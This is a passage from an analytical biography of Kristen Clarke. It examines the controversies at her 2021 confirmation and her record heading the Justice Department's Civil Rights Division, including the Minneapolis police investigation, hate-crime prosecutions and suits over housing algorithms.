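Critics were not satisfied, and the JNS commentary *What does it mean to actually oppose anti-Semitism* noted that the published interview did not contain the word "apologize". Clarke's opponents also brought up a statement she signed in 2019 supporting Tamika Mallory, a Women's March leader whom critics accused of antisemitism. Clarke replied that thousands of people had signed the statement and that it denounced antisemitism.

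Several Jewish witnesses and groups thought the charge of antisemitism was unfair. The Jewish Council for Public Affairs, which represents 125 local councils and 16 national agencies, met Clarke in March and then told the committee that the accusation was "baseless", though it said its letter was not an endorsement. Pine (2021), who had represented Jewish students on a Harvard race-relations body in 1994, recalled that earlier visits by such speakers had been followed by silence between the two communities. After Martin's visit, the Black Students Association and Hillel held several joint discussions, which Pine credited to Clarke's leadership. Pine was writing in support of her nomination, but Kaunfer had mentioned plans for such discussions at the time.

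Given this and her later work for Sabbath-observing employees and against neo-Nazis, the invitation looks like a student leader's bad decision and poor evidence of how she would run the Division.

### "Defund the Police"

The *Newsweek* article was harder to attribute to youth, because Clarke wrote it in June 2020, seven months before her nomination, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. Its headline was "I Prosecuted Police Killings. Defund the Police—But Be Strategic". She told the committee that she did not support defunding the police, that an editor had picked the headline, and that it did not fit the piece well. In her written answers, she said she could not recall whether she had discussed the headline with the editor, and that she usually deferred to editors on headlines.

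The article's text is closer to its headline than that suggests. Clarke's *I Prosecuted Police Killings. Defund the Police—But Be Strategic* (2020) called for "defunding policing operations" that had exposed Black people to violence, and for spending the money on other services. She wrote three times that "we must invest less in police", first in favour of social workers, then of support staff in schools, and then of mental-health care. She gave the example of Atatiana Jefferson, whom an officer in Fort Worth, Texas, shot dead through a window after a neighbour reported an open front door. Clarke thought Jefferson would have lived if the city had sent a social worker. She also wanted an immediate end to the federal "1033 program", which passes surplus military equipment to police forces, and suggested that Washington could refuse money to departments with a long record of violence.

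She did not call for abolishing the police. She distinguished her proposals from the pledge by most of Minneapolis's city council to "dismantle" its force, and presented them as a strategic reading of a slogan that others used more broadly. Her denial was accurate if "defund" means abolish, but many activists used it to mean moving part of the police budget elsewhere, which she supported in the article.

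Cornyn asked Clarke at the hearing whether she still wanted to divert police funds. According to Courthouse News' *Justice Nominee Couches Her Rhetoric, but Republicans Won't Be Swayed* (2021), she said she had been writing about how to divide a limited budget, and that Biden's promise of $300 million in new police funding had changed the situation. New money removes some of the need to choose, but it doesn't address the part of her original argument that police should not be handling school discipline or mental-health emergencies at all.

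### The tweets

At the Lawyers' Committee, Clarke had used Twitter to attack politicians and judges by name. She called Murkowski "disgraceful" and dismissed Manchin's praise of Martin Luther King as "hollow words". These comments became awkward when she needed both senators' votes. She also described the judges Trump had appointed as "primarily white male extremists" and wrote that Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, was "so easily unhinged".

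When Tom Cotton asked whether she stood by the remarks about the two senators, Clarke wrote that she regretted "the tone I occasionally took" and welcomed the chance to "lower the temperature". She gave the same answer about the judges, without naming any extremists or withdrawing the description. She went further on Kavanaugh, saying his conduct on the Court had been what the public expects of a justice, Fox News (2021) reported.

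Clarke had also called the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Masterpiece Cakeshop* "devastating". The Court had sided with a Colorado baker who refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple. She told the committee that the Court had missed an opportunity to discourage discrimination, but promised to follow the ruling. Clarke had also repeated as fact the actor Jussie Smollett's false report of a racist and homophobic attack while police were still investigating it. She later wrote that she had fallen for a hoax and regretted it.

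Clarke made her account private in March after receiving death threats, about which she consulted the Justice Department. Cotton objected that this kept journalists and the public from reading her past statements. She had offered the committee's staff from both parties access to the account, so senators on the committee could still check those statements.

### The voter-intimidation cases

Two older cases were more relevant to how Clarke might use the Division's powers, because in both the Justice Department had accused Black defendants of violating the Voting Rights Act. If she thought the Act protected only minority voters, that would be a serious objection to her running the Division.

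In 2005 the Department sued Ike Brown, the Democratic Party chairman in Noxubee County, Mississippi, for discriminating against white voters. Clarke left the Department the following year and later said the case's voter intimidation claim was weak. A federal court had agreed, as she noted in her written answers, but the same court ruled in 2007 that Brown had intentionally discriminated against white voters, so the Department won its main claim. Lee asked three times what she had thought of the rest of the case, and she said she did not recall having an opinion.

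The New Black Panther Party case began on election day in 2008, when two party members stood outside a Philadelphia polling place in military-style clothing, one of them carrying a billy club. The Justice Department filed a civil suit in January 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration. That May, under Obama, it dropped its claims against everyone except the man with the club, and it won an injunction against him. Clarke, then at the Legal Defense Fund, had met department officials after the suit began, and Republicans suspected that she had pressed them to drop it. She told Lee that she had discussed publicly available information about the case but had not engaged in any advocacy.

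Clarke changed one part of her testimony. At the hearing, she said she might have publicly called this case weak too. When Lee later asked in writing which part was weak, she replied that she had checked her past statements and appeared never to have said so. In 2009 she had written to the *Washington Times* that she was not following the suit closely. Her correction covered only public statements, so it could not settle what she had said in private.

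Neither case shows that Clarke opposed protecting white voters. She could doubt one legal claim and still want the Act enforced for everyone, and the judge in Brown's case shared that doubt. When Cotton asked whether the Department should act against racial discrimination in voting whoever the victims are, Clarke answered that no eligible voter should face it, regardless of race.

### The police endorsement and the 2024 dispute

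Clarke also had to correct her statement at the hearing that she was proud to have the endorsement of the National Association of Police Organizations, which represents rank-and-file officers. When Cotton asked for a copy, she admitted that there was no endorsement. The association had written only that it looked forward to working with her if the Senate confirmed her. Yet two other answers in the same set still listed it among the groups whose endorsement or support she was proud to have. That looks more like careless editing than an attempt to mislead, since every senator could read the correction.

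Cotton had also asked Clarke whether, as an adult, she had ever been arrested for or accused of committing a violent crime, and she had answered "No". In 2024 she acknowledged an arrest from nearly two decades earlier and said she had not believed she had to disclose it because it had been expunged. Some Republicans called for her removal, saying she had misled the Senate. Their criticism of her candour was fair, because Cotton's question made no exception for expunged arrests.

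## Leading the Civil Rights Division, 2021 to January 2025

Clarke took over the Division in late May 2021, four months into the Biden administration. Some of the cases now most associated with her had already begun. In April, Attorney General Merrick Garland had opened investigations of the Minneapolis and Louisville police. Federal grand juries had also indicted the men who killed Ahmaud Arbery and the four officers involved in George Floyd's death.

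### What the head decides

Career lawyers recommend whether to open an investigation, whether to sue and what settlement to accept, and the Assistant Attorney General decides whether to follow their recommendations. The Attorney General can overrule any of these decisions. Prosecutors also need written certification, normally from the Division's head, to bring a case under the main hate-crime law. The head can recommend whether to appeal a loss, but the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, makes the decision.

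Career staff from the Division and the local US Attorney's Office ran the Minneapolis investigation, with help from more than a dozen outside experts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. City of Minneapolis* lists Clarke among the government's lawyers. As head of the Division, she was responsible for the findings, the settlement terms and the timetable, though she did not do the fact-finding herself.

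### The Minneapolis investigation

In 1994, after Los Angeles officers beat Rodney King, a Black motorist, Congress gave the Justice Department power to investigate whole police forces. The law forbids a police agency to engage in a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. The Department's *Investigation of the City of Minneapolis and the Minneapolis Police Department* (2023) defines this as violations that are "repeated, routine, or of a generalized nature", so one unlawful killing is not enough. If the Department has reasonable cause to believe that a pattern exists, it can sue for court-ordered changes. Most cities negotiate instead and sign a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce, usually with an independent monitor to check progress.

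Garland opened the Minneapolis investigation on 21 April 2021, the day after a state jury convicted the officer Derek Chauvin of murdering Floyd. Over the next two years the investigators went on more than fifty ride-alongs, heard from over two thousand residents and local organisations, and studied police data from 2016 to 2022. In June 2023 they reported four patterns:

- excessive force
- discrimination against Black and Native American people
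- violations of free speech, including retaliation against protesters and journalists
- discrimination against people with behavioural health disabilities, partly by sending armed officers to calls that did not need them

For the first finding, they read the files on all 19 police shootings in the period and hundreds of less serious incidents. In one case, an off-duty officer fired at a car carrying six people within three seconds of getting out of his own. Other officers had just told the driver to reverse down the street. Officers used neck restraints in at least 198 encounters, 44 of which ended without an arrest. About three quarters of reported uses of force involved no violent or weapons offence.

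The city and the Department took another eighteen months to agree on a decree. It would have required officers to try to calm situations before using force, and the city to investigate complaints properly and improve its response to mental-health calls. They filed it in court on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, but it still needed a judge's approval.

The new administration obtained several delays, at least one of which the city opposed. On 21 May the administration asked Judge Paul Magnuson to dismiss the case. In *The U.S. Department of Justice's Civil Rights Division Dismisses Biden-Era Police Investigations*, the Justice Department accused Clarke's Division of treating statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, Clarke's successor, said the decrees took control of policing from local communities and gave it to "unelected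 and unaccountable bureaucrats". Six days after the request, Magnuson dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars the government from bringing the same claims again.

In *United States of America v. City of Minneapolis*, Magnuson (2025) added that he had "grave misgivings" about the decree. He doubted that the court had a real dispute to resolve, since both sides wanted the same thing. He objected to paying a monitor $750,000 a year when the city was short of officers, and complained that the Department had never stated how often the police broke the law.

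Magnuson had a point about the missing numbers. The investigators wrote that "a significant portion" of the 19 shootings were unconstitutional, but did not say how many. The Department's complaint about statistics is weaker because it applies mainly to the discrimination finding, while the excessive-force finding relied on case files and body-camera video.

The best argument against the decree was that Minneapolis already had a similar one. In 2023 the city had signed a court-enforceable agreement with Minnesota's Department of Human Rights, which Dhillon called "more than sufficient", according to KAXE's *Trump DOJ dismisses investigations of police in several cities including Minneapolis* (2025). However, the state's findings concerned race discrimination, while the federal ones also covered free speech and disability. The City of Minneapolis' *Department of Justice consent decree* (2025)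 records that Mayor Jacob Frey ordered city staff in June 2025 to carry out the remaining federal reforms, though a future mayor can cancel that order.

### Twelve investigations and no approved decree

Under Biden, the Department opened 12 investigations of police forces, ten of them after Clarke arrived. It completed ten of the 12 and reported violations in each. Two cities, Minneapolis and Louisville, agreed to consent decrees, but no court approved either. Judge Benjamin Beaton rejected the Louisville agreement on 31 December 2025, WKMS (2026) reported. Dhillon had already closed six other investigations, including those in Phoenix and Memphis, and retracted their findings.

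Clarke obtained one court-approved consent decree, with the police in Springfield, Massachusetts, in 2022, but it came from an investigation during Trump's first term. In a review for Reuters before the 2024 election, Lynch and Goudsward compared her record with the Justice Department's during Barack Obama's first term, when it opened 17 investigations and reached four settlements.

The timing mattered because a new administration can drop an unsigned agreement much more easily than an approved one. In 2017 Trump's first Attorney General, Jeff Sessions, tried to back out of a decree with Baltimore, but the judge let it go ahead. At the time of the Reuters review, Clarke's Division had completed only four of its 12 investigations. The last six sets of findings came out near the end of her tenure, too late to negotiate agreements. Even supporters complained about the delay. Nekima Levy Armstrong,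 a Minneapolis civil-rights lawyer, told The Marshall Project she was disappointed that the city's decree had taken so long (*Trump Is Backing Away From Police Reform*, 2025).

The Division took longer because it had to replace staff who had left under Trump, body cameras had produced far more video to review, and some cities resisted. Months before the findings were published, Phoenix told the Department that it opposed a decree. Christy Lopez, who had led these investigations under Obama, also blamed Garland, whom she considered less committed to them than his predecessors. But Minneapolis had agreed in principle to a decree in June 2023, and eighteen months was a long time to settle the terms with a willing city. An earlier filing would have had a better chance of approval, although Magnuson might still have rejected it.

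Some state and local officials objected to any federal involvement. Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, called the findings on Oklahoma City "another Biden administration overreach". Clarke answered this kind of criticism in an NPR interview, WUWF's *Minneapolis and DOJ reach agreement on police reforms following George Floyd murder* (2025). She described a decree as an agreed plan that avoids a court fight. She said that under older decrees, Seattle's police had cut their use of force by 60 percent and crime in Newark had fallen 40 percent. These figures count against the claim that decrees necessarily make cities less safe, but they don't show that the decrees caused the improvements, because Clarke did not compare those cities with similar ones that had no decree.

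### The prosecutions

Clarke's criminal cases lasted better. Three white men chased Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, as he ran through a Georgia suburb in February 2020, and one of them, Travis McMichael, shot and killed him. The Division charged all three with attempted kidnapping and with interfering with Arbery's rights because of his race. It used the older civil-rights law, so prosecutors had to prove that the men had a racial motive and that Arbery was using a public street.

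In January 2022 the Division agreed to a plea deal that would have let Travis McMichael and his father, Gregory, serve the first thirty years of their sentences in federal prison, which many prisoners prefer to state prison. Arbery's parents were furious. Clarke said she had agreed only after the family's lawyers told her that the family did not object. The judge rejected the deal, and three weeks later a jury convicted the McMichaels and their neighbour William Bryan. The McMichaels received life sentences plus extra years for gun offences, and Bryan received 35 years. On appeal, Travis McMichael's lawyer accepted that his client had acted from racism but argued that the neighbourhood's streets were not public, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *US appeals court upholds hate crime convictions of 3 white men* (2025). A split appeals court upheld the convictions in November 2025.

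In the Floyd case, Chauvin pleaded guilty in December 2021 to violating the rights of Floyd and, in a separate incident, a 14-year-old boy. The judge sentenced him to more than twenty years. In February 2022 a jury convicted the other three officers, Tou Thao, J. Alexander Kueng and Thomas Lane, of failing to give Floyd medical aid. It also convicted Thao and Kueng of wilfully failing to stop Chauvin. Federal prosecutors have rarely charged officers who stand by while a colleague kills someone.

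The Tyre Nichols case is unfinished. In January 2023 five Memphis officers beat Nichols after a traffic stop, and he died three days later. Two of them, Emmitt Martin and Desmond Mills, pleaded guilty to federal charges. In October 2024 a federal jury convicted the other three, Tadarrius Bean, Demetrius Haley and Justin Smith, of obstructing justice by trying to cover up the beating, but convicted only Haley of violating Nichols' rights. A state jury later acquitted all three of state charges.

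In August 2025 a second federal judge ordered a new trial for three former Memphis officers, after defence lawyers argued that the trial judge was biased because he believed at least one of the officers was in a gang, according to CBS News' *Judge grants new trial for 3 Memphis ex-officers*. Trump's Justice Department appealed to save the convictions, according to its *United States' Motion to Dismiss Cross-Appeals* (2025). Fleming's *New trial appeal in Nichols case still pending, cross-appeals denied* reported that the appeals court had dismissed the officers' own appeals but not yet decided the government's.

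The Division also prosecuted six Mississippi officers, five of them Rankin County deputies, who broke into a house in 2023 and tortured two Black men. All six pleaded guilty and were sentenced to between 10 and 40 years in prison. Clarke then opened an investigation of the sheriff's department. The investigation ended in December 2026 with no finding of ongoing violations, according to ABC News' *DOJ finds no ongoing civil rights violations by sheriff's department* (2026), although the Justice Department said it would keep monitoring the office because of past gaps in supervision.

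The Division sometimes described its results as record-setting, but the published counts only partly support this. By late 2023, the Department had charged more than 100 people with hate crimes since January 2021, or over 30 a year. From 2005 to 2019, federal courts finished cases against 310 hate-crime defendants, or about 21 a year. The first figure counts people charged and the second counts defendants whose cases had ended, but together they suggest a real increase. The number of police investigations under Clarke, however, was well below the number in Obama's first term.

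### Voting, lending and clinics

Clarke's first big lawsuit challenged SB 202, a Georgia election law. The Department filed it on 25 June 2021, eight years to the day after *Shelby County* freed Georgia from preclearance. Without preclearance, the Department had to sue under Section 2 while the law was in force. It chose to argue that legislators had intended to discriminate against Black voters, pointing to rules that shortened the time for requesting postal ballots, limited drop boxes and banned people from giving food or water to voters waiting in line. Intent is difficult to prove, and in October 2023 a judge refused to suspend the contested rules before trial because the challengers had not shown that they were likely to succeed.

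The redlining initiative, which began in October 2021, produced more results. The Division relied on the same kinds of evidence as New York had used against Evans Bank, and lenders usually settled on similar terms. By October 2024 the Department counted 15 settlements worth more than $150 million, and it added a small one in January 2025. It called the $31 million settlement with City National Bank in Los Angeles its largest redlining settlement ever. That is true only if penalties are excluded, because the 2015 settlement that the Department and the federal consumer-finance regulator reached with Hudson City Savings Bank was worth nearly $33 million, including a $5.5 million penalty.

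Republicans objected most to Clarke's use of the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, a 1994 law against blocking or attacking abortion clinics, pregnancy centres that oppose abortion, and places of worship. The Division charged dozens of anti-abortion activists but only a handful of people for attacks on pregnancy centres, although such attacks increased in 2022 after a draft of the Supreme Court's abortion ruling leaked. Critics thought this confirmed the doubts they had raised in 2021 about Clarke's even-handedness. Garland replied that activists blocked clinics in daylight and on camera, while vandals attacked pregnancy centres at night.

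His explanation is plausible, since some of the blockaders had broadcast themselves live. The Division also charged four people over attacks on Florida pregnancy centres, using the same civil-rights conspiracy offence that it used against clinic blockaders. Nobody can tell from the totals whether the Division applied the law unevenly without knowing how many suspects the police identified on each side. Critics also asked why it did not use the Act's protection for places of worship, which Clarke had invoked as a private lawyer for Metropolitan AME Church. Prosecutors had another law for attacks on religious property, but it is less useful against people who only block a door.

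| Action | Result by January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia election-law suit | No trial; rules stayed in force | Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered its dismissal in March 2025; private suits continued |
| Redlining initiative | 16 settlements, just over $150 million | Courts ended several early in 2025 at the government's request |
| Clinic-access prosecutions | Dozens of convictions | Trump pardoned 23 activists in January 2025, and the Department sharply limited new cases |
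| Prosecution of Brett Hankison, who fired into Breonna Taylor's building in Louisville | Conviction in November 2024 | The Department asked for one day in jail; the judge imposed 33 months |
| Louisville police decree | Awaiting a judge's approval | Judge dismissed the case in December 2025; the city hired its own monitor |

### Automated systems

The Division also applied older civil-rights laws to software. In June 2022 it sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act and settled the same day. It objected to tools that let advertisers choose who saw housing advertisements by traits such as race and sex, and to Meta's own algorithms, which used such traits to decide which eligible users saw them. Meta agreed to drop one targeting tool and build a system to narrow the gap between the audience an advertiser selected and the people who saw the advertisement. An outside reviewer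 would check the results until June 2026. Meta also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, but this was a trivial sum for the company, so the changes to its system mattered more. The settlement bound only Meta and meant that no court ruled on whether its algorithms had broken the law.

Two Black women who paid rent with housing vouchers sued SafeRent, a company whose scores help landlords choose tenants. They said the scores gave too much weight to credit history and ignored the vouchers. In January 2023 the Division and the federal housing department filed a statement of interest, which gives a judge the government's view without making the government a party. They argued that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies as well as landlords. The judge, who was free to disagree, let the main housing claims proceed, and SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without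 admitting fault. In April 2023 the Division and the federal agencies for consumer finance, employment discrimination and trade issued a joint statement that existing laws apply to automated decisions. The statement created no new duties. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, the kind brought against SafeRent. Private plaintiffs can still bring them under the Fair Housing Act.

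### Later posts, and the Division under Harmeet Dhillon

Clarke joined Howard University School of Law for the 2025–26 academic year as the Earl C. and Anna H. Broady Chair. According to Howard University School of Law's *Kristen Clarke appointed Earl C. and Anna H. Broady Chair*, the post involved teaching a civil-rights course and the school's Civil Rights Clinic. On 25 March 2026 the NAACP (2026) announced her appointment as general counsel, in charge of its lawsuits and legal advice to its board. She kept her post at Howard. The new job put her in opposition to the Trump administration, since the NAACP had sued in 2025 over Trump's order requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote.

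By then Dhillon had pushed out hundreds of longtime attorneys and used the Division's powers to pursue the president's agenda, according to Lucas (2026) in *Reshaped civil rights mission at Justice Department transforms its work, workforce*. One of the main projects was suing states for their full voter rolls. Cohen and Rivas (2026), in *Harmeet Dhillon, architect of Trump's failed voter roll crusade, resigns*, described the results as an unbroken run of defeats. They wrote for Democracy Docket, which opposes the administration on voting rights.

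Dhillon resigned on 5 November 2026, two days after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. She told Fox News that she had decided weeks earlier and that the White House had asked her to wait until after the vote (Phillips, Norman-Diamond and Spunt, 2026, *DOJ civil rights chief Harmeet Dhillon resigns*). Trump named Craig Trainor acting head. Eighteen civil-rights organisations asked Trump on 17 November to withdraw the appointment (CBS News, 2026, *Civil rights groups raise concerns over new acting chief*).
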